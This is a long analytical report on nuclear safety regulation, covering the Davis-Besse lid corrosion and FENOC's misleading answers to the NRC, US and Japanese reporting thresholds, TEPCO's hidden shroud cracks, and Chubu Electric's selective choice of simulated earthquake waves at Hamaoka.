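In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. Such a crack can cut a nozzle loose, and the pressure could then shoot it out of the lid. On 8 August the NRC sent operators a bulletin, an urgent request for information that they must answer. It asked those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Operators met the deadline at all but two of these reactors. The operator of D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan proposed mid-January, and FENOC wanted to wait until Davis-Besse stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

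To justify the delay, FENOC had to rely on its inspections of 1996, 1998 and 2000. The task force later compared FENOC's written answers with the videotapes and other records, and found that they differed on points including how much acid had been on the lid, how much of the lid staff had been able to inspect, and what evidence they had for blaming the flanges. FENOC also showed NRC staff still pictures of clean nozzles, but not the tapes they came from. Earlier, in April 2001, FENOC had told a visiting NRC commissioner in slides that staff had cleaned and inspected the lid at past shutdowns and had found no leaks.

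The company did disclose part of the problem. One former manager told the task force that he had informed NRC staff that some acid remained after the 2000 cleaning. In slides from November 2001 and January 2002, the company acknowledged that deposits would hide some nozzles from view. But it left out the amount and colour of the acid, and the colour was the strongest evidence that steel was corroding. Some of the people who prepared these presentations had watched the tape of the 2000 cleaning in autumn 2001.

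### The order that the NRC shelved

NRC staff already thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and a FENOC manager agreed cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's licence required it to shut down for any leak through the vessel itself. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to enforce this requirement, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down to look. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this a Catch-22.

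The NRC staff therefore drafted a shutdown order on a different ground, that a hazardous condition might exist. In its 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after it found control room staff asleep there in 1987. The staff had no guidance for such a decision, so they used the five safety principles they applied to licence changes. In September they judged that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met that one.

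At the end of November, NRC officials told FENOC that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to prevent it. The next day FENOC proposed to shut down by 16 February 2002, lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted the proposal within days and dropped the order. Some NRC staff were uneasy, but none told managers that the cracking was likely severe enough to eject a nozzle.

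One NRC official described these concessions to GAO as "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would barely slow the cracks over seven weeks. Staff saw value in having an operator ready, but after agreeing to the delay, the NRC learned that this person would have other duties.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had agreed to a later shutdown largely to spare FENOC the cost of an early one. The NRC denied this. GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and did not send FENOC its reasons until a year later, long after workers had found the hole.

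### The risk estimate

Several officials told GAO that they had relied on a calculation of the risk. The NRC estimated that a cracked nozzle had about 1 chance in 50 per year of failing and opening a hole in the cooling system. FENOC supplied the other figure, a 1 in 370 chance that such a hole would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives the added risk:

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 per year

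For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the added risk of core damage at about 1 in 200,000. (Simply scaling down the yearly figure gives about 1 in 140,000.)

Both figures were too high by the agency's own standards. It generally refused a licence change that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 or more per year, and the estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that. For a temporary relaxation of the rules, it suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million in its guidance, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. Officials replied that seven weeks was a short time and that they had accepted greater risks at other plants. They also disputed that they had used the 1 in 200,000 figure, although it appears in the written assessment they sent to FENOC.

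Three professors of nuclear engineering who advised GAO thought the true risk was even higher. NRC staff had left corrosion of the lid out of the calculation. They had also considered only cracks running around a nozzle, as at Oconee, but the crack that caused the damage at Davis-Besse ran along the nozzle. The staff had not calculated the margin of error either, and the professors believed it would have been wide enough to make the estimate's value doubtful.

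Overlooking the corrosion was the most serious error but also the most forgivable, because almost everyone in the industry made it. The NRC had less excuse for accepting a number that exceeded its own limits. But GAO's auditors said they could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because there were so few records and no proper guidance to measure it against.

### Evidence the NRC already had

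NRC inspectors had known about most of the signs of corrosion for years, so FENOC's incomplete answers do not fully explain why the agency missed it. The inspectors' supervisor noted the clogged filters and the cooler cleanings in his daily logbook over about three years, and usually raised such matters at the regional office's morning meeting. In 1999, five consecutive inspection reports mentioned the leakage. In 2000, the NRC adopted an oversight process that kept minor issues out of its reports. The leak was within the permitted limit, so the reports stopped mentioning it. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the NRC's best, until workers found the hole.

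The inspectors may also have seen pictures of the lid. A FENOC official told GAO that during the 2000 shutdown he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember this but said he had no reason to doubt it. He said he would not have thought the photographs important at the time and would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting. The other resident inspector did not remember the photographs either. The senior inspector at the time told the task force that he had known of acid on the lid, which he remembered as white, but had not followed it up or told his supervisor.

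There were other chances to notice the leaking acid. A second NRC inspector was watching tests of a weld on the lid the same week workers filmed the acid. In early 2001, a team reviewing how the plant dealt with its problems had a list of short summaries, one mentioning acid leaking from the openings around the lid. The full report behind that summary included photographs and an estimate of 15 gallons of deposits, but the team did not select it for review.

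Gaps in training and staffing contributed to these failures, so it would be unfair to blame only the carelessness of a few people. None of the inspectors whom the task force interviewed had received training in boric acid corrosion. For about a year from late 1998, when the filters and coolers were at their worst, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999 the plant received 1,422 hours of inspection, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. The regional office was busy with plants it considered worse, and it rated Davis-Besse a good performer partly because it had not closely examined the evidence of a leak.

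In its reply to GAO, the NRC stressed that it has to rely on operators for complete and accurate information. That is true, and the task force thought that accurate answers in the autumn of 2001 might have led the agency to find the damage a few months earlier. But proper attention to the deposits in the spring of 2000 might have revealed it almost two years earlier.

### Discovery, penalties and trials

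Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Workers tested the nozzles from below, found cracks in five of them, and began repairs. In early March, as they withdrew a cutting machine from nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped over, although more than six inches of solid steel should have held it upright. They cleared away about 900 pounds of acid and found the hole in the steel.

The plant stayed shut for two years. FENOC replaced the lid and the plant's management, and spent about $640 million, more than half of it to replace the electricity the reactor would have generated. The NRC gave the corrosion a red finding, its most serious grade.

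The criminal case concerned what people had told the NRC. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a case as long as the company meets certain terms. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations while trying to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run into 2002. This admission falls a little short of a confession, but it covers knowing falsehood and not just carelessness.

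That same month a federal court in Ohio issued an indictment against David Geisen, who had managed design engineering at the plant, and two other men, Andrew Siemaszko and Rodney Cook. Jurors acquitted Cook on all counts and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko on three counts each of concealing a material fact and making false statements. The court sentenced both men to three years' probation and fined Geisen $7,500 and Siemaszko $4,500. Both appealed.

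The verdicts therefore concern intent to mislead the regulator and do not show that anyone at the plant knew about the hole. FENOC has maintained that nobody recognised the corrosion until March 2002, and the inspection evidence makes this plausible, since no one had seen the steel. A person can deceive a regulator about the quality of an inspection while sincerely believing that a better one would have found nothing serious.

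### The task force's findings and what changed

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable but happened because the NRC, the plant and the industry had not learned from leaks and corrosion elsewhere. It also found that FENOC had not given safety problems the attention they needed, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had. The task force's 51 recommendations dealt mostly with the NRC. They included better inspection of corrosion programmes, training for inspectors, closer attention to small leaks, and more checking of what operators tell the agency.

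The NRC rejected two of these recommendations as unnecessary and had carried out 21 by March 2004. It also turned down two of GAO's five recommendations, though GAO stood by both. GAO wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, which the NRC said it already had, and a way to spot early signs of declining safety at a plant, which the NRC thought would draw it into managing the plants.

The most concrete reform was a 2003 order that required operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect the lid's surface and test the nozzles for cracks before they could leak. In 2010, Davis-Besse staff carried out one of these inspections and found that nozzles had cracked again. According to the NRC digest, the cracking could have led to a situation like that of 2002 without the inspection.

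## What an operator must report and what it may leave out

FENOC got into legal trouble for the answers it gave in 2001, after the NRC asked about its inspections. In the years before that, few of the warning signs at Davis-Besse had required the company to report anything. TEPCO hid its cracks even though no law required it to report findings from voluntary inspections. What a regulator learns therefore depends partly on where the rules set the reporting threshold and how they word it. The states that have passed AI incident laws also had to choose a threshold and its wording.

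### Four kinds of reporting threshold

American reactor rules include four kinds of reporting requirement. They can require a report when someone has come to harm, when the plant is in a certain physical condition, when the operator has broken another rule, or when somebody judges that a problem is significant.

| Basis of the threshold | American example | What it catches | What it misses | Who decides |
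|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | A contaminated worker goes to hospital | Injuries and releases | Near misses and slow damage | Hardly anyone needs to |
| Physical condition | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor | Visible or measurable faults, often before harm | Anything below the line or unmeasured | The regulator, in advance |
| Broken rule | The reactor runs in a state its licence forbids | Breaches, even harmless ones | Dangers that no rule covers, and breaches nobody notices | The operator, who must recognise the breach |
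| Judgement of significance | A safety barrier is "seriously degraded" | Unforeseen dangers | Whatever the operator considers minor | The operator, at first |

A reporting rule based on harm is the easiest to apply, because establishing that someone was hurt doesn't require an engineer. But it requires a report only after the harm has happened. It would have missed the cases in the last two sections, since neither the hole at Davis-Besse nor TEPCO's cracked shrouds injured anyone.

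A physical limit can trigger a report earlier. The regulator chooses the limit in advance, when no particular restart depends on it, and an honest operator only has to read an instrument. But each limit covers a single quantity, so checking how much water a plant loses does not show where the water went.

Requiring operators to report rule violations is a good way to catch near misses. An operator may have to report that it ran a plant for longer than allowed with a pump out of order, even if nobody needed the pump. The requirement also produces many reports of trivial lapses.

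A duty to report anything significant can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which is probably why regulators keep such wording. But the operator first judges what is significant, and the regulator may never hear of a case that the operator considered minor. One commenter, summarised in the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), estimated that each operator evaluates 30 to 40 events a year and concludes that it need not report them. Most of those conclusions may well be right, but an outsider would need the operator's own files to check them.

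### What Japan required before 2003

Hanaoka, who reconstructed the TEPCO affair largely from newspaper reports, writes that the law did not require utilities to report the results of their own inspections. The government later asked them to report voluntarily, but it gave no clear criterion for which flaws to report. A TEPCO engineer examining a cracked shroud in the 1990s therefore had no stated crack depth or length at which the request applied.

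Japan's technical standards were much stricter. They applied the requirements for new parts to old ones, so a reactor had to stay as good as new for as long as it ran. American operators had a separate standard for running reactors. Under such a standard, which the Japanese call a maintenance standard, engineers can calculate how large a crack can grow before the part becomes unsafe, and keep the part in service until then. Japanese engineers could do the same calculation, but they had no accepted way to use the result.

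Hanaoka concludes that operators had to stop the reactor to repair any crack, however small. According to TEPCO's explanation of the affair, repairs could be slow because the ministry tended to take a long time to approve untried repair methods, and almost all work inside a reactor was done under water by remote control. Reporting a crack could therefore delay a plant's restart.

Practice seems to have been somewhat looser than the standard. In 1986 staff at Fukushima Daiichi 1 found very small cracks in the bolts that hold down the top of the shroud, and they kept the reactor running. According to TEPCO's list of cases, the company told the ministry in 1987 and replaced the last of the cracked bolts in 1989. It also gave the ministry its plans for a similar replacement at Fukushima Daiichi 6, then spread the work over 1988 and 1989. So the ministry apparently let the repair of a disclosed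 crack wait, at least when the crack was in an easily replaced bolt. Repairing a shroud was a much bigger job. When TEPCO reported some of the shroud cracks at Fukushima Daiichi 2 in 1994, it also repaired them. The evidence suggests that disclosing a shroud crack generally meant repairing it, but not that every disclosure meant an immediate shutdown.

Specialists had known for years that Japan needed a maintenance standard. Noriko Kimoto, a member of the government's Atomic Energy Commission, said the ministry had felt unable to propose one because, after a decade of accidents and mishaps, the public would have objected to any rule that let reactors run with defects. The newspaper Yomiuri likewise said critics would have called the reform a favour to the utilities. Opinion had turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In a long-running poll by the newspaper Asahi,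 opponents of expanding nuclear power outnumbered supporters for the first time that August, by 41% to 34%, and by 1990 opposition had reached 53%. Hanaoka puts much of the blame on officials, whose inaction left plant engineers to work around a standard that made little technical sense on their own.

### Why TEPCO's staff did not report

TEPCO says its staff feared that reports would delay a restart, and the reasons it gives include "a lack of clarity concerning the level of problems to be reported", the as-new standard and slow approvals. Staff came to want to avoid reporting problems that had nothing to do with safety, then persuaded themselves that they had no duty to report them. TEPCO calls this a "mistaken idea" and attributes it partly to fear of the public's reaction and partly to "overconfidence that they understood nuclear power best". The same habit made staff reluctant to tell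 the towns around the plants about problems.

Nobuya Minami, TEPCO's president, said much the same when he announced his resignation. He admitted it sounded like an excuse, but he thought a standard forbidding even the smallest flaw was unrealistic and had put heavy pressure on staff.

This explanation is convincing for some of the 29 cases. Most of the nine that TEPCO had judged unnecessary to report involved only worn wedges or small gaps in jet pumps. One concerned very small cracks in an access hole cover, which workers found and repaired during a planned replacement. In another, GE had damaged a guide on a steam dryer and then repaired it. But such a judgement can stand for a long time without anyone outside the company checking it. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 5, staff found gaps and wear in a jet pump in 1988. By the time they added an extra wedge as a precaution in 2000, other jet pumps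 had gaps too.

Uncertainty about what to report is a much less convincing explanation for the shrouds. In 1994, TEPCO reported cracks that ran almost all the way around the shroud at Fukushima Daiichi 2. During the next inspection, in 1995 and 1996, staff found more cracks of the same extent and left them out of the Japanese report. They could hardly have been unsure whether the ministry wanted to know about such cracks, since TEPCO had reported some the year before.

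In October 2001 the ministry required TEPCO to report its plans for inspecting shrouds. Even then, TEPCO did not mention the signs of cracks that earlier inspections had found at three reactors (Fukushima Daiichi 4 and Fukushima Daini 2 and 4). NISA was already looking into the informant's letter at the time.

The vague rules also made it harder to punish anyone. NISA suspected breaches of the law in six cases but decided against criminal charges or administrative penalties over the inspection records because it could not establish a clear violation. By contrast, the containment leak test had a legal limit and a government inspector, and the case led to a one-year shutdown order.

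### The reform of 2003

In October 2003, Japan began requiring utilities by law to carry out the inspections they had previously run voluntarily, and a new body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, reviewed them. Operators also had to include quality assurance and maintenance in each plant's safety rules, and the government began making unannounced inspections.

The maintenance standard was the other half of the reform, and regulators were applying it before the rest took effect. By early 2003 they had used it to approve three reactors to run with cracks, according to The Japan Times: TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 3, Chubu Electric's Hamaoka 4 and Tohoku Electric's Onagawa 1. For Onagawa 1, NISA concluded that the shroud would pose no hazard for five years even if the cracks kept growing. It based its decision on whether the uncracked parts could withstand an earthquake, and it required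 further checks of the cracks at regular inspections.

In the same report, NISA admitted that it had seen streaky patterns on the Hamaoka 4 shroud in 2001 and failed to recognise them as cracks. Better reporting rules would not have helped in this case, because nobody knew there was a crack to report.

The reform made it easier for engineers to disclose a crack, because reporting one no longer meant having to repair it immediately. Hiding a crack also became riskier, because the law now required the inspection that found it. But the company still made the first assessment of how fast the crack would grow, so it could rate the crack as less serious than it was.

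It is hard to tell how well the reform worked. The 199 falsified government tests that TEPCO admitted in 2007 all dated from 2002 or earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the scandal itself must have frightened people into behaving better. By 2006 the ministry was confident enough to plan to go further, replacing the government's periodic inspections with operators' own and giving officials stronger powers to inspect without notice.

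### What American operators must report

Two federal regulations cover most events at American reactors. The first, 10 CFR 50.72 (section 50.72 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires the operator to notify the NRC quickly, usually by telephone. For events short of an emergency, the deadline is one, four or eight hours, depending on the event (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021). The second, 10 CFR 50.73, requires the operator to send a written account, called a licensee event report, within 60 days.

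| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency, or a deliberate departure from the licence to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the licence requires; a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor; a planned news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; a major loss of emergency communications; a contaminated person sent to hospital |
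| 60 days | A written report on most of these events, and on running the plant in a way the licence prohibited |

The four-hour deadline applies to events where the NRC might have to act promptly or answer public concern. The eight-hour deadline applies to events that might need a response, such as a special inspection, within about a day. Officers at the NRC's operations centre answer the telephone day and night and record every call. The agency normally publishes the notice on its website by the next business day. The written report comes later but is far more useful to other operators, because it describes what failed and why.

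Several of these duties depend on the meaning of words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could". The NRC's handbook, NUREG-1022, gives examples of what to report, but operators told the agency that these words still lead to "strenuous debates", both inside companies and with the NRC.

Operators must report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency or communicate with the outside, and the NRC used to receive hundreds of these reports a year. In a 2014 revision of the guidance, the NRC endorsed more specific criteria written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association. This cut the number to about 50 or 60 a year, although the regulation had not changed. The revision did what it should if the missing reports concerned trivial faults, but the totals alone don't show whether some useful warnings were lost too.

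A third regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information an operator gives the NRC, and the records the rules oblige it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Some omissions are therefore illegal, such as leaving a material fact out of an answer. The operator must also report, within two working days, any information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already covers it. An operator that fails to identify the information as significant, whether through carelessness or self-serving habits of thought, does not violate this reporting requirement.

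### The Davis-Besse leak under these rules

Two limits in the Davis-Besse licence mattered for the leak at nozzle 3. The plant could lose up to 1 gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources, but none through the pressure boundary, meaning the metal walls of the vessel, pipes and nozzles that hold the water in.

FENOC later estimated that the nozzle leaked 36 gallons a day, 2.5 percent of the 1,440 allowed for unidentified leakage. If total leakage had exceeded the limit, the operator would have had a few hours to reduce it before having to start shutting down the reactor, and it would have had to call the NRC within four hours of starting the shutdown. Leakage stayed below the limit, so neither the shutdown nor the call was required.

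The plant did, however, breach the ban on leaks through the pressure boundary as soon as water came through the nozzle wall. FENOC ran the reactor in breach of its licence for years, and nobody reported it because nobody had established where the water came from. Staff calculate unidentified leakage by measuring how much water the system has lost between two times and subtracting the losses they can explain. They can't tell from the result whether the remaining water leaked from a valve, a bolted joint or a crack in the vessel.

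The law treated leaks differently depending on their source. The plant could keep running with a leaking flange above the lid if the leak stayed within limits, but it had to shut down for a much smaller leak through a nozzle. So when staff blamed the flanges for the acid on the lid, they were choosing the explanation that let the plant keep running. They may have believed it, but the reporting rules gave them no incentive to check by cleaning the lid and looking, which was the surest test.

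A rule based on harm would not have required the operator to report a hole through more than six inches of steel. The duty to report a seriously degraded safety barrier would certainly have covered it, but that duty also depended on somebody finding the hole, or at least drawing the right conclusion from the rust-coloured acid.

The regulation on complete and accurate information fits the events of autumn 2001 much better. Once the NRC's bulletin had asked about nozzle inspections, an answer that left out the amount and colour of the acid could be unlawful even if every sentence in it was true. The NRC learned little from the rules that required FENOC to volunteer information. It had more power over the company once it asked a specific question, but even then FENOC did not answer candidly in time.

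### The notices that the NRC may drop

The industry has wanted fewer prompt notices for years. In 2018 NEI asked the NRC to abolish all prompt notices for non-emergency events. It argued that operators already tell the resident inspector at the plant, that the calls distract staff dealing with the event, and that the public can read the written report within 60 days. It also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never taken the kind of urgent action that a four-hour or eight-hour deadline implies.

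The NRC rejected most of this in 2021. It pointed out that operators inform the resident inspector voluntarily, and that if a safety system started on a Friday night, the inspector might not hear until Monday morning. It also gave examples of its own prompt action. In January 2015 a winter storm cut off outside power to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and the reactor tripped. About ten hours later the operator reported further complications, and the NRC's response centre began monitoring the plant, although the event did not meet the criteria for an emergency. After both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped that year, the agency decided on a special inspection within about a day.

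These examples refute NEI's "never", but they don't show frequent use. The NRC carried out 140 inspections in reaction to events from 2006 to 2018, about 11 a year, but only four in 2018. The agency partly agreed with the industry that reporting is a distraction. Reporting a press release takes one call, while deciding whether a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" can take a lot of engineers' time. Some members of the public asked in response whether an operator without enough people to decide if an event was reportable had enough people to deal with the event.

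The commissioners let the staff draft a narrower rule, on condition that it neither pushed the work onto resident inspectors nor left the agency too poorly informed. The NRC staff had themselves warned that dropping some notices "could unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. Their plan, set out in the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), would end the prompt notices for six kinds of event:

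- a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor
- the activation of certain safety systems
- a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job
- a news release or a notice to another government agency about a safety matter
- the transport of a contaminated person to hospital
- a major loss of emergency communications, response or assessment capability

Most of these are matters of plain fact. The staff would keep the notices for seriously degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions, two of the categories whose wording causes the arguments, and would issue guidance to clarify them. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the reports most likely to concern real danger, but a larger share of the remaining notices would then depend on the operator's judgement.

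Operators would still have to send a written report within 60 days for three of the six, but the regulations don't require one for the news releases, the hospital cases or the losses of emergency capability. For those, the staff argued that ordinary inspections would keep the agency informed. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the commission has since voted to cut baseline inspections.

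The expected saving was small, between $3.7 million and $4.7 million for the industry and the NRC together over the life of the rule. That is at most about $50,000 for each of the more than 90 reactors in the United States. One member of the NRC staff formally objected that the plan would reduce openness and shift work to resident inspectors, which the commissioners had forbidden. In a separate dissent, a staff member proposed keeping the three notices about safety systems but giving operators longer than eight hours to make them. This would have addressed much of the industry's complaint about distraction with little loss to the public record. That staff member also urged the agency to keep the notice about lost emergency capability, or at least to ask the states first, since they would have to protect people living near the plant.

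The plan's subject then became part of a much larger project. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and in September 2026 the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules under that order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the changes include updating the requirements for nonemergency events, clarifying the rules on reporting defects, and reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the new framework "maintains strong safety margins while eliminating unnecessary constraints". The 2024 plan is a reasonable guide to what the update might contain, though the commission was free to change more or less than the plan proposed. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300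 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so the existing notices remain in force for now.

The Davis-Besse case does little to support either side. The corrosion there went on for years without triggering a safety system or sending anyone to hospital, and the notices now in dispute would not have revealed it.

### Do strict rules or vague ones cause concealment?

Haruki Madarame of the University of Tokyo, who chaired a government panel on inspections, blamed the TEPCO scandal on overly strict rules. If the rules allow no damage at all, he said, people at the plant have room to decide for themselves that damage is not damage. His colleague Shunsuke Kondo stressed that the rules were vague, and called on the government to urgently specify what size of flaw an operator had to report.

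Vague rules alone do not seem to push operators towards silence. American operators complained that unclear rules led them to report too much and then retract notices they had not needed to send. They reported less when the guidance on emergency capability became more specific. In Japan, where rules were also unclear, operators kept quiet. The two countries differ in many ways, but the consequences of reporting probably explain much of the contrast. An American operator that reported a doubtful event usually faced a telephone call and some paperwork, and it risked a violation if it kept quiet. A Japanese operator that reported a cracked shroud faced a possibly long repair, and the law did not clearly punish silence.

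Precise rules did not prevent concealment either. The containment at Fukushima Daiichi 1 had a numerical leak limit, but staff rigged the test. Kondo's proposal would probably have settled the cases of worn wedges and tiny cracks, but it would not have stopped staff from rigging the leak test.

The evidence therefore favours Madarame's explanation. TEPCO's staff hid cracks mainly because disclosing them would have triggered repairs and lost time, though the vague reporting threshold gave them an excuse. A low reporting threshold need not cause concealment if little follows automatically from a report. Japan's reform cannot be used to confirm this, because it relaxed the repair rule and tightened the inspection duty in the same year.

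However, relaxing a strict trigger is not always safe. The shroud cracks grew slowly, and engineers could estimate how long the part would last. But a leak through the wall of a reactor vessel is a sign that a crack has already gone all the way through, and at Davis-Besse a very small leak let acid eat a hole in the lid. A rule that tolerated such leaks below a certain rate would have made it easier for FENOC to admit to the leak, but would also have made it legal.

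## Choosing favourable earthquake data at Hamaoka

An operator can mislead a regulator without altering any results by running a calculation thousands of times, keeping the results it likes, and saying that it followed a neutral rule. This is called selective evidence. The false account of how the results were chosen is a falsification and the missing results are an omission, but every submitted figure may be real, so someone who checks only those figures will find nothing wrong. In the cases exposed in 2002, TEPCO's staff deleted records of cracks and rigged tests, but Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, misled the regulator about its Hamaoka plant mainly by selecting which results to use.

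### Why the assumed earthquake matters

Hamaoka, Chubu's only nuclear plant, is on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, in the area where Japan expects a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Two of its five reactors are permanently closed. The other three shut down in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima accident. To restart units 3 and 4, Chubu had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA as Japan's nuclear regulator.

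The design-basis ground motion is the strongest shaking that a plant must be able to withstand. Engineers state its peak in gal, a unit of acceleration (gravity is about 980 gal), and calculate the stress it would put on each building, pipe and support. If the stress exceeds a part's limit, the operator must strengthen the part or show by closer analysis that it would hold. A higher design-basis figure can therefore add years of work or make a plant not worth restarting.

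*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), written for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, identifies parts of Hamaoka where stress reached about two-thirds of the limit in an older analysis at 800 gal. At 1,200 gal, those parts would be at their limit if stress rose in proportion, though in practice the rise is not exactly proportional. Delay was also expensive, because the idle plant cost Chubu about 240 billion yen a year, according to *中部電力・浜岡原発、内部通報の後にまた隠蔽* (2026), from the Japanese business site coki.

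### What Chubu said and what its staff did

Part of the assessment used a computer method that simulates a large earthquake by combining many small ones. Random numbers determine some details of how the fault breaks, so each run produces a different wave. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it made 20 waves for each case, averaged them, and used the wave closest to the average as the "representative wave". This is a sensible way to avoid an unusual result, provided that Chubu made only those 20 waves for each case.

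Chubu's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, submitted in March 2026, describes two other procedures. From 2012 at the latest, staff in its civil engineering section made many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, and picked the set they preferred. The wave they submitted was the closest to the average of its own set, but the NRA did not know about the other sets.

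The second procedure dates from 2018. That May the NRA told Chubu to consider an earthquake on A-17, a fault near the site, and to assume that earthquakes there could start at a shallower depth. Chubu moved the upper edge of the earthquake zone from a depth of 8 km to 5 km and had to recalculate. This time none of the sets had a suitable representative wave. Staff therefore put every wave, about 2,000 in the report's example, into a spreadsheet and looked for those that stayed within a design curve they already had. They chose one, then selected 19 others so that the chosen wave would be the closest to the average of the 20.

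For earthquakes involving several linked faults, staff expected such severe results that they went straight to the second procedure. Before choosing a wave, they also consulted the engineers responsible for the plant's equipment and buildings, which they would have had no reason to do if they were looking for a typical wave.

The design curve, which came from a separate method, had a horizontal peak of 1,200 gal. The NRA broadly accepted that figure in September 2023, nine years into its review. Kamisawa guesses that staff chose waves to keep the simulated earthquakes from greatly exceeding it, and Chubu's description of the search supports this guess.

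According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRA found that Chubu had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

Chubu's March report covers 225 representative waves. Documents showed the first procedure in at least 105 cases and the second in only three, but employees said in interviews that they had used the second in 80. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found in September 2026 that at least 208 of the 225 cases involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that there were too few records to decide the other 17.

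Chubu may not have underestimated the shaking in all 208 cases. The committee avoided describing every case as an underestimate, and Chubu said in March that it did not know what a proper selection would have produced. The 1,200 gal figure may be adequate, but Chubu's submissions cannot establish that.

### How a low wave becomes the average

A small invented example shows how the two procedures work. It uses sets of five waves instead of 20 and describes each wave by its peak alone. A computer produces three sets, in this order:

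- Set A: 900, 1,050, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,450 gal
- Set B: 860, 1,020, 1,110, 1,250 and 1,360 gal
- Set C: 780, 940, 1,060, 1,150 and 1,320 gal

| Procedure | Waves shown to the regulator (gal) | Average | Representative wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one set, as promised | 900, 1,050, 1,200, 1,300, 1,450 | 1,180 | 1,200 |
| Make three sets and keep the lowest | 780, 940, 1,060, 1,150, 1,320 | 1,050 | 1,060 |
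| Choose the wave first, then its companions | 780, 860, 900, 940, 1,020 | 900 | 900 |

In the last row, staff want the 900 gal wave from set A, which is 280 gal below that set's average. They group it with two waves from set B and two from set C, which makes the average of the five exactly 900 gal. The computer produced all five waves, and a regulator who repeats the arithmetic will get the same answer.

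Real waves are harder to match, because Chubu compared them across a range of vibration periods and in three directions. But staff with thousands of waves to choose from have far more combinations to try.

### Records that would expose the choice

The most useful record is a complete log of the runs, with the random numbers and time of each. In the example, it would list 15 waves with an average of about 1,117 gal, and the 900 gal wave would be the third lowest. It would also show that the five submitted waves came from three different sets. A note of when and why staff chose the representative wave would show that they chose it before the waves submitted with it.

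Chubu kept few records of how staff chose the waves. Staff gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails instead of a written specification, and a small group reviewed the choice of waves without documenting its reasons. The contractor's reports left out the waves that nobody selected, so Chubu could not reconstruct how staff had chosen among the sets. But some reports mentioned that there were many sets, or that staff had swapped waves, which contradicted what Chubu had told the NRA.

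A regulator could also run the simulation itself. New simulated waves in the example would probably average well above 900 gal, which would cast doubt on the submission even without the operator's files. The NRA did not do this at Hamaoka. Akahata reports that in November 2026 a Communist member of parliament, citing the lawyers' findings, said Chubu's staff had feared such a check most. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that the agency was considering making operators keep important data traceable but would not run its own checks.

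### Pressure from above and warnings from below

The committee concluded that management had contributed to the misconduct by reprimanding staff for delays in the review. In November 2018 Satoru Katsuno, then Chubu's president, attributed the slow progress entirely to the company's lack of effort. The committee thought that reprimands over unachievable schedules could drive people to act improperly, though it did not object to schedules as such. According to Akahata, it also described how staff justified their conduct on the grounds that the plant was safe anyway, the NRA's criticisms were unconvincing, and the reactors had to restart soon.

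Staff were choosing among sets by 2012, but Chubu did not apply for the review until 2014, so pressure over the review cannot fully explain the practice. It better explains why they continued, and why they went further in 2018 when the NRA asked for a more severe earthquake.

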